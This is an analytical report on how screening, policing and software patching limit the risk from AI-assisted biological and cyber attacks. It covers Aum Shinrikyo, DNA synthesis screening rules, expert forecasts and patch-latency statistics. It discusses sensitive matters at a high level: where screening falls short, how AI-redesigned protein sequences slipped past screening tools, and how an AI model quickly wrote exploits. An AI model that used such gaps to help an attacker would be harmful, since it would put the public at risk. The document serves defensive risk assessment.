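The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had resources that most plotters lack, including thousands of members, great wealth, trained scientists and its own laboratories. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but these attempts caused no known deaths. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Nobody recognised the releases as biological attacks until after police arrested members in 1995, so for years they were missing from records of failed attacks.

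Aum did make sarin, a nerve agent. Members released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. The subway attack killed far fewer people than Aum intended because the sarin was impure and the method of release was crude.

The police had reason to investigate Aum long before the subway attack. In November 1989, a lawyer who was campaigning against the group disappeared with his wife and baby son, and there was an Aum badge in their flat. Aum members had murdered all three. After the Matsumoto attack, police suspected a local man whose wife had been gravely injured by the gas. Neighbours of an Aum site complained of fumes in the summer of 1994, and by late that year police had found chemical traces of sarin production in the soil there. They planned to raid the group on 22 March 1995,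 but Aum expected a raid and attacked the subway on 20 March.

The case supports the claim that biological weapons are difficult even for a rich organisation. It is weaker evidence about future attackers, because the failures had particular causes. A knowledgeable adviser might have noticed that the strain was harmless, whereas advice would have helped less with problems of hands-on laboratory skill. The case also shows that a large group known to the authorities can commit murder and build weapons for more than five years without being stopped. Japan's police were cautious about a legally recognised religious body, and police elsewhere have since changed their methods. Even so, a model that applies an 80% interdiction rate from jihadist plots to other groups needs some reason to expect that the next group will attract suspicion as quickly as those plotters did.

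### How much can a clean record prove?

Even if something has never happened, its probability may not be negligible. Suppose an event has the same chance *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. No events in *n* trials rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*.

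Binder's database contains 28 biological attacks or attempts. None can have killed 1,000 people, because the known deaths from the database's 284 attacks of all types total 546. (Some death tolls are missing, but one that large would hardly have gone unrecorded.) The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/28, or about 11%, on the chance that an attempt kills that many. The attempts took place over 35 years, or 0.8 a year, so the data are consistent with up to one such attack every 12 years on average. These are upper limits, not best estimates, and most of the attempts were probably far too crude to kill on that scale.

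The rule also shows how much evidence an assessor needs to assume that police stop a large share of plots. To establish that a barrier stops at least 90% of attempts, the assessor needs about 30 attempts, all of them stopped, and to establish 98%, about 150. In the worked example at the start, the choice between 90% and 98% determined whether the whole effect of AI was cancelled. No public dataset contains 150 serious biological plots.

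The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that future attempts will resemble past ones. AI could make the second assumption false by giving attackers better advice or by drawing in different people. The 28 past attempts would then be less useful for predicting the next one than the calculation implies.

### Does AI make plots easier or harder to expose?

People who plan an attack often expose themselves by recruiting help, buying materials or talking about their plans. An AI system that answers a technical question can spare a plotter from asking another person, who might be an informant or call the police.

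In START's American data, one person acted alone in two thirds of the plots, but only 14% involved true lone wolves, who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with supposed allies. Among definite or possible lone wolves, 63% had at least some success, compared with 21% of all plots. If chatbots let more plotters stay completely alone, police could lose many of their usual leads.

However, the 63% figure should not be applied to a lone plotter with a biological weapon. Lone attackers often choose simple methods, which leave police less to notice. In the European Union in 2025, lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with blades. A chatbot also can't deliver materials. Some plotters described by Strom and colleagues asked a supposed ally for explosives, and a written answer would not have replaced those.

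An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a plotter needs four contacts, and each independently has a 20% chance of exposing him. His chance of escaping exposure by all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If an AI system replaces one contact, his chance of escape rises to 51%. But the company that runs the AI may notice his questions and alert the police. If that happens 20% of the time, his chance of escape returns to 41%, but if it happens only 5% of the time, his chance is still 49%. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider has a log of his questions.

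Logs help prevent an attack only if someone reads and acts on them beforehand. Europol describes two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives in September 2025 to attack a prominent public figure, and who were detected through their internet searches. In the same report, Europol notes that plotters used AI applications for preliminary research. The Belgian case shows that digital traces can expose a plot in time, but those traces were web searches, and Europol doesn't explain in its short account who noticed them.

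In other cases, the records came to light too late to stop the attacks. Las Vegas police said the soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning, which they learned after his death. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public on the internet. A man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had researched explosives with an AI chat program, according to the FBI. Prosecutors alleged that another person had sent him chemicals. If so, he still needed someone's help despite using the chatbot, and their contact did not expose him before the bombing.

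In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over violent content and considered alerting the Canadian police, but decided that the case did not meet its standard for doing so. In February 2026, the account's holder killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. No terrorist motive has been established, but a provider would face much the same decision in a terrorism case. A report might have prevented the killings, or police might have found too little to act on. A lower reporting standard would also send investigators many more reports about people who would never hurt anyone, and investigators may already have more reports than they can check.

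These few cases can't show whether AI has raised or lowered the chance of exposure. Investigators usually discover chatbot use after seizing a suspect's devices, so the cases mostly leave out people who asked for advice and gave up. To estimate how often provider monitoring stops attacks, an assessor would need to know how many dangerous users a provider flagged, missed and reported, and how many of those reports reached police in time.

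## How much protection does DNA synthesis screening give?

In synthesis screening, companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA check what each customer orders and who the customer is. Laboratories routinely buy this material from such companies, which build it to the sequence of genetic letters the customer sends. A plotter who gets advice from a chatbot may no longer need to talk to other people, but if he needs synthetic DNA he will usually have to deal with a supplier, so screening can expose someone the police had no reason to suspect. But an assessor who knows how often screening software recognises a dangerous sequence still knows little about how many attackers screening would stop.

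### The two checks

In the sequence check, software compares an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. In the customer check, the supplier establishes who is buying and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a sequence of concern (one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin), the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack is an executive at a DNA synthesis company and wants Congress to require screening, which would also make competitors who now skip it pay for it.

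Checking the ordered DNA sequence and checking the customer are each of little use alone. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so a supplier that refused every order matching one would block legitimate work. If a supplier checked only customers, it would depend entirely on their documents being genuine, and AI may make false identities easier to produce.

Suppliers perform most of the checks themselves. Many follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, that covers both sequences and customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, recommends that resellers also verify who receives sequences of concern and that everyone involved keep records of transfers.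 It also recommends that manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, check sequences before the machines make them.

Threat models treat DNA synthesis as a barrier because AI can supply a design but not the physical material. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) calls access to synthetic DNA critical for turning any biological design into a physical agent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a summary of a discussion among more than 50 experts, recommends screening as a "durable defense at the digital-physical boundary". It places screening between limits on AI models and public-health measures that reduce the damage from an attack.

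The word "any" in the 2023 paper is too strong for threat models that include all biological attacks. All biological attacks and attempts Binder recorded since 2011 involved toxins, and some toxins can be obtained without synthetic DNA. Screening matters more in a model of epidemics, where the attacker needs an agent that spreads.

### From detection rate to protection

A single percentage for screening can refer to any of four quantities:

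- **Coverage** (*m*): of the attackers who order DNA, the share whose order goes to a supplier that screens.
- **Detection** (*d*): of the dangerous orders that suppliers screen, the share that the check flags.
- **Follow-up** (*f*): of the dangerous orders flagged, the share that the supplier refuses, or that the authorities stop in time.
- **Other routes** (*r*): the share of attempts that need no order from a supplier at all.

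The share of all attempts that screening stops, *c*, is then

*c* = (1 − *r*) × *m* × *d* × *f*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of attempts need no DNA order, 80% of the rest use suppliers who screen, the software flags 95% of the dangerous orders those suppliers receive, and follow-up stops 80% of the flagged orders. Screening then stops 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 49%, of attempts, although the software's detection rate is 95%.

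| Change to the example | Share of attempts stopped |
|---|---|
| No change | 49% |
| Detection rises from 95% to 100% | 51% |
| Coverage rises from 80% to 100% | 61% |
| Follow-up rises from 80% to 100% | 61% |
| Every attempt needs an order | 61% |
| Coverage falls from 80% to 50% | 30% |

Perfect software would add less than three percentage points of protection, while fixing any one of the other weaknesses would add about twelve. The protection an assessor assumes also affects capability thresholds. In the worked example at the start, with 200 attempts and at most one acceptable success a year, an assessor who assumes screening stops 95% of attempts would allow AI to raise the technical success rate to 10%. If screening stops only 49%, the threshold falls to about 1%, which attackers already exceed without AI.

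The share of suppliers that screen can overstate coverage, because an attacker may look for one that doesn't. If nine in ten suppliers screen, coverage is 90% only for a buyer who picks one at random. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies would let an order through, which would keep an attacker's choice closer to random. With 80% as coverage and 90% as detection in the example, screening would stop 46% of attempts.

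Screening relies on people to follow up on flagged orders. In an older radio report by KBIA, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that genes keep getting cheaper while screening costs stay roughly fixed. Software handles most orders, but a near-match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. Most of that time goes to harmless customers. If suppliers receive a million orders a year, five of them malicious, and the software flags 95% of the malicious orders and 1% of the rest, staff have to find about five dangerous orders among 10,000 false alarms. They see real ones so rarely that only test orders can show how well they would handle them.

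A refusal alone may also achieve little. In the example, an attacker's order has a 61% chance of being stopped. If he could try twice more with the same odds each time, the chance that suppliers would stop all three orders would be 22%. Refusals can achieve more if suppliers also report suspicious orders to the police, who can then investigate.

### How well do the checks work in tests?

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders with 38 providers, and most of them shipped fragments of a controlled virus. A company might have shipped a fragment because its software missed the match or because staff saw the match and accepted the customer, so the test measured detection and follow-up together. It also counted companies, so it doesn't give the share of the market that screens well. An attacker would still have to do the laboratory work of turning fragments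 into a virus. Even so, the result makes it hard to defend a high figure for detection and follow-up combined under the rules of 2024. Those rules let providers choose their own screening software, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so quality could vary between companies.

Most screening tools look for resemblance to known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. In *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported testing screening tools on AI-designed variants of harmful proteins and found that some tools missed many of them. After toolmakers repaired their software, it caught far more of the variants but still missed some, including a few that computer predictions rated as likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the study did not show whether they would have been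 harmful.

This is a documented case of defenders adapting. An estimate of the detection rate made before the study would have been too high for AI-designed proteins, and one made just before the repair would have been too low once the repair was made. Even if the software stays the same, the overall rate changes with the share of dangerous orders that are redesigned. For example, a tool that flags 98% of ordinary dangerous sequences and 50% of redesigned ones flags 93% overall if one dangerous order in ten is redesigned, but 74% if half are. How far this applies depends on the attacker, since a novice may be unable to use a protein-design tool or judge what it produces.

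Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that from 13 October American rules would require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, whether or not they resemble a listed threat. As of 2 October, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

Monrad and colleagues no longer treat current screening as sufficient on its own. They write that many screening procedures may need further repairs because of new laboratory techniques and AI agents, and that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped. They are optimistic about the fixes under way but are prepared to give screening a lower priority if circumstances change. Sentinel Bio has long promoted screening, so this is stronger evidence against calling the defence "durable" than the same statement from a critic.

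### The law in late 2026

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), an executive order in 2023 made it a condition of federal funding, and another in mid-2025 revoked that requirement and left its future uncertain.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

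- screen every order above a minimum length, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Several provisions directly affect the four quantities. NIST will set a common standard for detection and will use test orders to check both the software and the suppliers, whereas the earlier system relied on companies to vouch for themselves. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which should improve follow-up. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

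Coverage improves less, because the policy applies only to those who take federal research money, not to private laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report that relays coverage by the journal *Science*, includes objections from specialists. Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers newly sold benchtop machines but leaves many existing ones in use, since it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins without requiring them to. She also noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways that don't begin with synthesis. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

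Congress could extend the screening duty to all gene synthesis providers. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make them screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. Neither this bill nor a similar House bill had become law by 12 November, when NTI called on Congress to combine them.

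The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in December 2025. The act includes new biosecurity safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, but it was still a proposal when an Austrian parliamentary committee debated it on 7 October 2026 (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026). It therefore imposes no screening duty yet. In June, EU governments agreed a position on a companion directive, but that directive deals with genetically modified microorganisms and organ processing (National Law Review, *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology*, 2026).

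The UK government published screening guidance in 2024, which suppliers follow voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses British, European and New Zealand initiatives alongside American policy. It suggests that American rules on market access may lead suppliers elsewhere to screen for commercial reasons.

### What do experts expect screening to achieve?

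Nobody can measure how many epidemics screening has prevented, so some assessors turn to expert forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked how the estimate would change if AI gained certain abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain defences.

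| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk | Equivalent to one epidemic every |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% | 250 years |

In the influenza scenario, screening and model safeguards together cut the risk by 68%, almost back to its starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives a figure only for the combination in its summary. If each defence cut the risk by the same proportion, each would remove about 43% on its own. But one of them could also account for nearly all of the reduction. The 0.4% estimate doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind, so assessors can't use it to measure the effect of screening alone.

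The 0.4% figure also depends on demanding conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute used "mandatory screening" to mean that major economies legally required companies to screen both customers and orders. The model safeguards were protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and a requirement that the most advanced models be closed, so that users could not download them. The American policy of November 2026 is much narrower, and the European one is still a proposal. A developer that cited the 0.4% figure for a release in late 2026 would be assuming laws that governments have not passed.

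An elicited forecast records what informed people believe would happen under the stated conditions. It can show which defences they consider important and whether they disagree, but it does not measure how well a defence works. These forecasts are also hard to test against experience. By the rule of three, even if the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic to rule out a risk above 0.3% with 95% confidence.

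Respondents who hear that AI matched leading virologists by early 2026 may conclude that AI is advancing quickly in general, and raise their estimates for that reason too. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore include more than the effect of better troubleshooting advice. Estimates that assume mandatory screening may likewise reflect more than the effect of screening, since a world in which major economies had agreed to require it might also be better prepared in other ways.

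Some of the forecasts were soon tested. Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts badly misjudged when AI would gain this ability, though their estimates of its consequences could still be right. Later, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, generalists predicted the result of a laboratory trial with novices more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large outbreak. They also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double, which suggests they thought other obstacles would limit the effect of better laboratory skills.

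### How much credit does each kind of rule justify?

When screening is voluntary, an assessor can credit only the screening that suppliers have been shown to do. Membership of an industry body shows only that a company has promised to screen, and Gammack, whose own company screens, calls the arrangement largely an honour system. Companies that skip the checks save money and may win orders that others turn away. Voluntary screening can still stop careless or poorly informed attackers, so it deserves some credit, but the result of the 38-provider test is a reason to keep that credit low.

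A screening rule tied to research funding directly covers orders from funded laboratories, which matters in a threat model about an insider at a university. It doesn't cover an outsider with no grant, so protection against him depends on whether suppliers extend the same checks to private customers. The White House anticipated in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that other research funders might adopt the requirements of its earlier funding rule, but that would still leave out a buyer with no grant. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that such rules can drive rapid adoption across the market, but only if Congress writes them into law so that companies don't expect the next administration to reverse them. NTI points out that nothing obliges suppliers with both funded and private customers to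 screen everyone, and that those serving only private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. An assessor should therefore wait for evidence that suppliers screen private orders before counting on this wider protection.

A universal mandate removes that uncertainty for domestic suppliers if it is enforced. It doesn't affect other routes, and it affects foreign suppliers only if they change their practice to keep access to the market. The invented figures below show how these differences might affect an outsider. They assume that a fifth of attempts need no DNA order in any of the cases, and that many suppliers extend their checks to private customers under the funding rule.

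| Rule | Coverage | Detection | Follow-up | Share of attempts stopped | Capability threshold in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 60% | 80% | 60% | 23% | 0.6% |
| Funded research only, with wide spread | 80% | 95% | 80% | 49% | 1.0% |
| Universal | 98% | 95% | 80% | 60% | 1.2% |

On these numbers, better standards for detection and follow-up account for more of the improvement than the last step to universal coverage. If the funding rule failed to spread, the last step would account for more. Coverage would still be at 60%, the rule would stop only 36% of attempts, and a universal mandate would add another 23 percentage points.

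Analysts also have to base the credit they give screening on the protection in force at the time of the assessment. The American policy takes effect in stages and reaches full force in October 2027. NIST's duties depend on available funds, and a later administration can revise the policy. If a developer releases a model in December 2026, most of the policy's protection will not yet be in force. If the model's weights can be downloaded, people will still be able to use it after the policy takes full effect, and after any later repeal of the policy.

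## How quickly are software flaws patched, and how many never are?

A software fix protects only the machines whose owners install it, whereas a DNA supplier's improved screening applies to all its later orders. Many owners take months to install a fix or never do. An assessor who counts on patching to stop attacks is therefore making an assumption about how many machines will still lack the fix when attackers are ready.

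### From discovery to installation

A flaw usually passes through four stages: somebody discovers it, somebody discloses it, the software's maker releases a fix, and owners install it. The order can vary. In an older analysis of public vulnerability records, Lidestri and Rowe of the US Naval Postgraduate School found that makers released fixes before disclosure about as often as after it, and by similar margins.

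Patch latency is the time between a fix becoming available and its installation on a given system. Until a fix exists, owners can only limit access to the machine or accept the risk.

The security company Tuskira tracked 1,596 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had found in open-source software. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, only about 6% had a visible fix when Tuskira counted. Testing a released fix commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages, and longer for embedded or regulated systems. Tuskira estimated, from the usual steps rather than from measurements, that it takes three to five months to get from a private report to an installed fix.

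### How long do owners take?

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and most patching statistics concern those flaws. The list had about 1,500 entries in February 2026, and CISA recommends fixing most of them within 21 days.

Few organisations manage that. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon, found that 31% of breaches between November 2024 and October 2025 began with a software flaw. Flaws were a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (Verizon, 2026) adds that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43.

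The rating agency Moody's found slower repair in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026), published in April and based on internet scans of about 9,500 organisations. Half of the listed flaws had disappeared from the scans after 87 days, compared with 107 days for other flaws and 59 days for flaws that ransomware groups had used. Moody's repeated the 87-day and 107-day figures in October, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* notes that the data still dated from February, so the repeated figures aren't evidence that patching speed held steady over the summer.

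*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a third figure that looks far better, a median of nine days from detection to closure. Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied patching records to Verizon and sells tools for automating repairs. In the same records, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and 9% had no prospect of closure. The median includes only flaws that somebody closed, so it can stay at nine days however many machines owners neglect. Moody's also counts flaws that the owner has never noticed, because its data come from outside scans.

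Patching speed also depends on the type of machine. The median time to patch is about two weeks for Windows workstations and more than a month for Windows servers, according to Microsoft data reported in Cybernews's *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*. Network appliances can go unpatched for more than a year. These include the firewalls and remote-access gateways that attackers favour, according to research by the security company Flashpoint in TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*. An average over all machines would therefore overstate patching speed in a threat model where the attacker enters through a firewall.

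### Why published times to exploitation disagree

Time to exploitation is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers. Published figures range from months to negative numbers, which mean that attackers used the flaw before it was disclosed. Flashpoint's average for 2025 was 44 days. VulnCheck, another security company, found a median of 80 days, although attackers used 23.4% of the flaws within a day of publication. Rapid7's average for the third quarter of 2026 was three days, based on 43 newly exploited flaws, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

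*M-Trends 2026* (Google Cloud, 2026) reports that exploits began 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* (The National CIO Review) gives Mandiant's average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation as minus seven days. A negative time means that attackers used the flaw before it was disclosed. A single very early attack can make the average negative. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 90 days before disclosure, another on the day of disclosure, and three others 5, 20 and 30 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus five, and owners had some warning in three of the five cases. Anyone assessing patching should separately count flaws that attackers used before a fix existed, since no owner could have patched them in time.

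The most dramatic figure comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. In spring 2026 it put the average at under 20 hours. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* repeated the figure with a warning that it might not be as relevant as it looked. There are several reasons for caution:

- **What ends the count.** The Zero Day Clock's own description takes the earliest date from any of its exploit sources and speaks of the "first working exploit". A researcher's demonstration could therefore end the count before anyone had attacked a real system.
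- **Recent years look faster.** The Zero Day Clock's method page groups flaws by year. A flaw from 2018 has had eight years to attract an exploit, but one from 2026 enters the data only if an exploit appeared within months, so slow cases are missing from the latest group.
- **Old years look slower.** CISA began its list only in November 2021. Where a date for a 2018 flaw comes from that list, the flaw seems to have gone unexploited for nearly three years or more, even if attacks began earlier.
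- **Selection.** The clock rested on 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, which Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, calls a tiny fraction of all vulnerabilities. Microsoft counts only about 2,000 flaws with known attacks among nearly 383,000 disclosed since 1999. A typical flaw is never exploited at all.

The Zero Day Clock's reading also varies widely. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* reported about one day, while StackHawk, a security vendor, reported minus 23 hours.

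The time attackers take to exploit flaws has probably shortened. Flashpoint's average fell from 115 days to 44 in a year and VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80, and in each case the same firm produced both figures. AI could shorten the time further. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes an experiment in which Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 published Firefox fixes in about twelve hours. Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of 25 flaws took a month or longer to be exploited.

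Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said in October that AI had caused a surge in the discovery of software flaws, but that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked described AI as a working part of an attack.

### How many machines are still open?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw affects 100,000 machines that attackers can reach. Owners never patch 10% of them. They patch the rest with a half-life of 60 days, which means that in every 60 days they fix half of the machines still waiting. The number open after *t* days is

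open machines = 10,000 + 90,000 × 0.5^(*t*/60)

About 99,000 machines are still vulnerable on day 1, 74,000 on day 30, and 21,000 after 180 days. An AI system that only shortens exploit writing from 30 days to one therefore adds 25,000 possible targets, an increase of about a third.

How much the extra speed is worth depends on how fast owners patch:

| Half-life of patching | Open on day 1 | Open on day 30 | Open on day 180 | Added by moving from day 30 to day 1 |
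|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 16,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 7 days | 92,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 77,000 |
| 60 days | 99,000 | 74,000 | 21,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 year | 100,000 | 95,000 | 74,000 | 5,000 |

Faster exploit writing does the most harm to fairly diligent owners who patch in a week or two, because they used to finish before attackers arrived. It changes little for owners who patch within hours, who are still safe from nearly all attackers, or for those who take a year, who were already exposed to slow ones. A threat model that assumes prompt patching protects the middle group should assume much less protection once AI can write exploits in a day.

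The measurements are consistent with a wide range of half-lives. Abbasi's figures of 35% open after 28 days and 9% never closed fit a half-life of about 15 days. Moody's 87 days fits a half-life of about 75 days, assuming that a tenth of cases never close. An attacker with an exploit on day 30 would find about a third of the machines open in the first case and more than three quarters in the second. These are shares of possible targets, and attackers will not reach all of them.

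### Who never patches?

Some machines are never patched, which leaves targets even for attackers with modest abilities. In the example with a 60-day half-life, an attacker who needs six months to get an exploit working still finds 21,000 machines open, nearly half of which will never be patched. After a year 11,000 are still open, and almost all of them will stay that way.

Some of these machines have no fix to install because the maker has stopped supporting them. Lidestri and Rowe found that patching slowed markedly five years after a product's release. Industrial equipment often has a fix that the operator can't easily apply. Moody's, drawing on guidance from the US standards agency NIST, explains that operators have to test updates extensively and fit them into maintenance windows, and that an update may interrupt production.

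Elsewhere, fixes are usually delayed by a shortage of staff or the fear of breaking something. *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (OpenSSF, 2026) reports a survey of 308 people working on software security. The most common reason they gave for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). Small organisations are likely to suffer most from a shortage of specialists, but large ones also leave some machines unpatched. Moody's found old, listed flaws at 78% of the organisations with the largest number of important internet-facing systems and at 7.2% of those with the fewest. Part of the difference comes from simply having more machines. If each machine has a 1% chance of being neglected, an organisation with ten machines has about a 10% chance of neglecting at least one, and an organisation with 500 is almost certain to.

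Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports data from the security company Detectify in which public bodies did worst, resolving 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 46.2% at consumer-goods companies. The article's headline figure is that 86% to 97% of open serious flaws were over 90 days old, but the share of old flaws in a backlog is a poor guide to how many flaws stay unfixed for long. If a team learns of ten flaws a month, fixes nine within a week and never fixes the tenth, about four fifths of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old after two years.

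WannaCry showed how much damage an attack can do after a fix is released. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for the flaw that the US National Security Agency had developed. WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and spread by itself between machines, struck on 12 May, two months after the fix. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Some victims used versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported, but many could have installed the March fix. In June, after weeks of worldwide publicity, the NotPetya attack used the same flaw. In the worked example, 55,000 of the 100,000 machines are still vulnerable after two months.

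Flaws become less attractive to attackers as they age. According to jcmunera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a blog post on the full report, the chance that attackers will use a listed flaw again drops by about half at 30 days, again at 90 days and again at around nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. An assessor who assumes that 10,000 unpatched machines remain just as likely to be attacked every year would therefore overstate the danger. But the decline reflects what attackers have found worthwhile so far, and it could weaken if AI made old exploits easier to adapt and use.

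### Should a threat model count old flaws?

Some threat models treat an AI system as dangerous only if it can find new flaws. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which focuses on hardened targets, is close to this. Using such a model amounts to assuming that defenders have patched every known flaw. Other threat models also count the reliable use of known flaws, so they set a much lower capability threshold.

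Much of the evidence on past attacks supports counting old flaws. Flashpoint found that more than 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years were already known when attackers used them. Moody's found that breaches were more common in sectors where more organisations had left listed flaws unpatched for at least 45 days, but saw no clear link between breaches and the average speed of repair. It explains this by noting that attackers need only one weak point, so a few neglected machines can matter more than the typical one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because sectors with many exposed systems would tend to have both more old flaws and more breaches.

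The argument for counting only new flaws is that an AI system may add little risk by helping criminals exploit old ones, since they can already buy or download tools for that. Verizon found that when attackers used AI to develop malware, the median technique already appeared in 55 known examples. New flaws also give attackers access to careful organisations that have patched the old ones.

Suppose that every capable group breaks into 1% of the machines open to it, with no overlap between groups. If AI gives two groups a new flaw with no fix, they can each try all 100,000 machines and together break into 2,000. If AI instead raises the number of groups able to use a six-month-old flaw from 40 to 50, the ten extra groups break into 2,100 of the 21,000 machines still open, which is about the same harm. If no group could use the old flaw without AI, AI would add all 50 groups, and they would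 break into 10,500. The harm AI adds through old flaws therefore depends mostly on how many attackers lack the skill to use existing tools, which a test of whether the model can find new flaws does not measure.

### Automatic updates and isolation

Automatic updates shorten the delay. Cutting the half-life from 60 days to seven reduces the number of unpatched machines on day 30 from 74,000 to 15,000. But 92,000 are still unpatched on day 1, so faster updating protects far better against slow exploit writers than fast ones. Anthropic chose Firefox for its experiment partly because the browser updates itself, which makes it a best case for defenders. Even so, the first exploit was ready 18 days before the corrected version shipped. Automatic installation can't shorten that gap, but more frequent releases can. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has moved minor updates from monthly to weekly.

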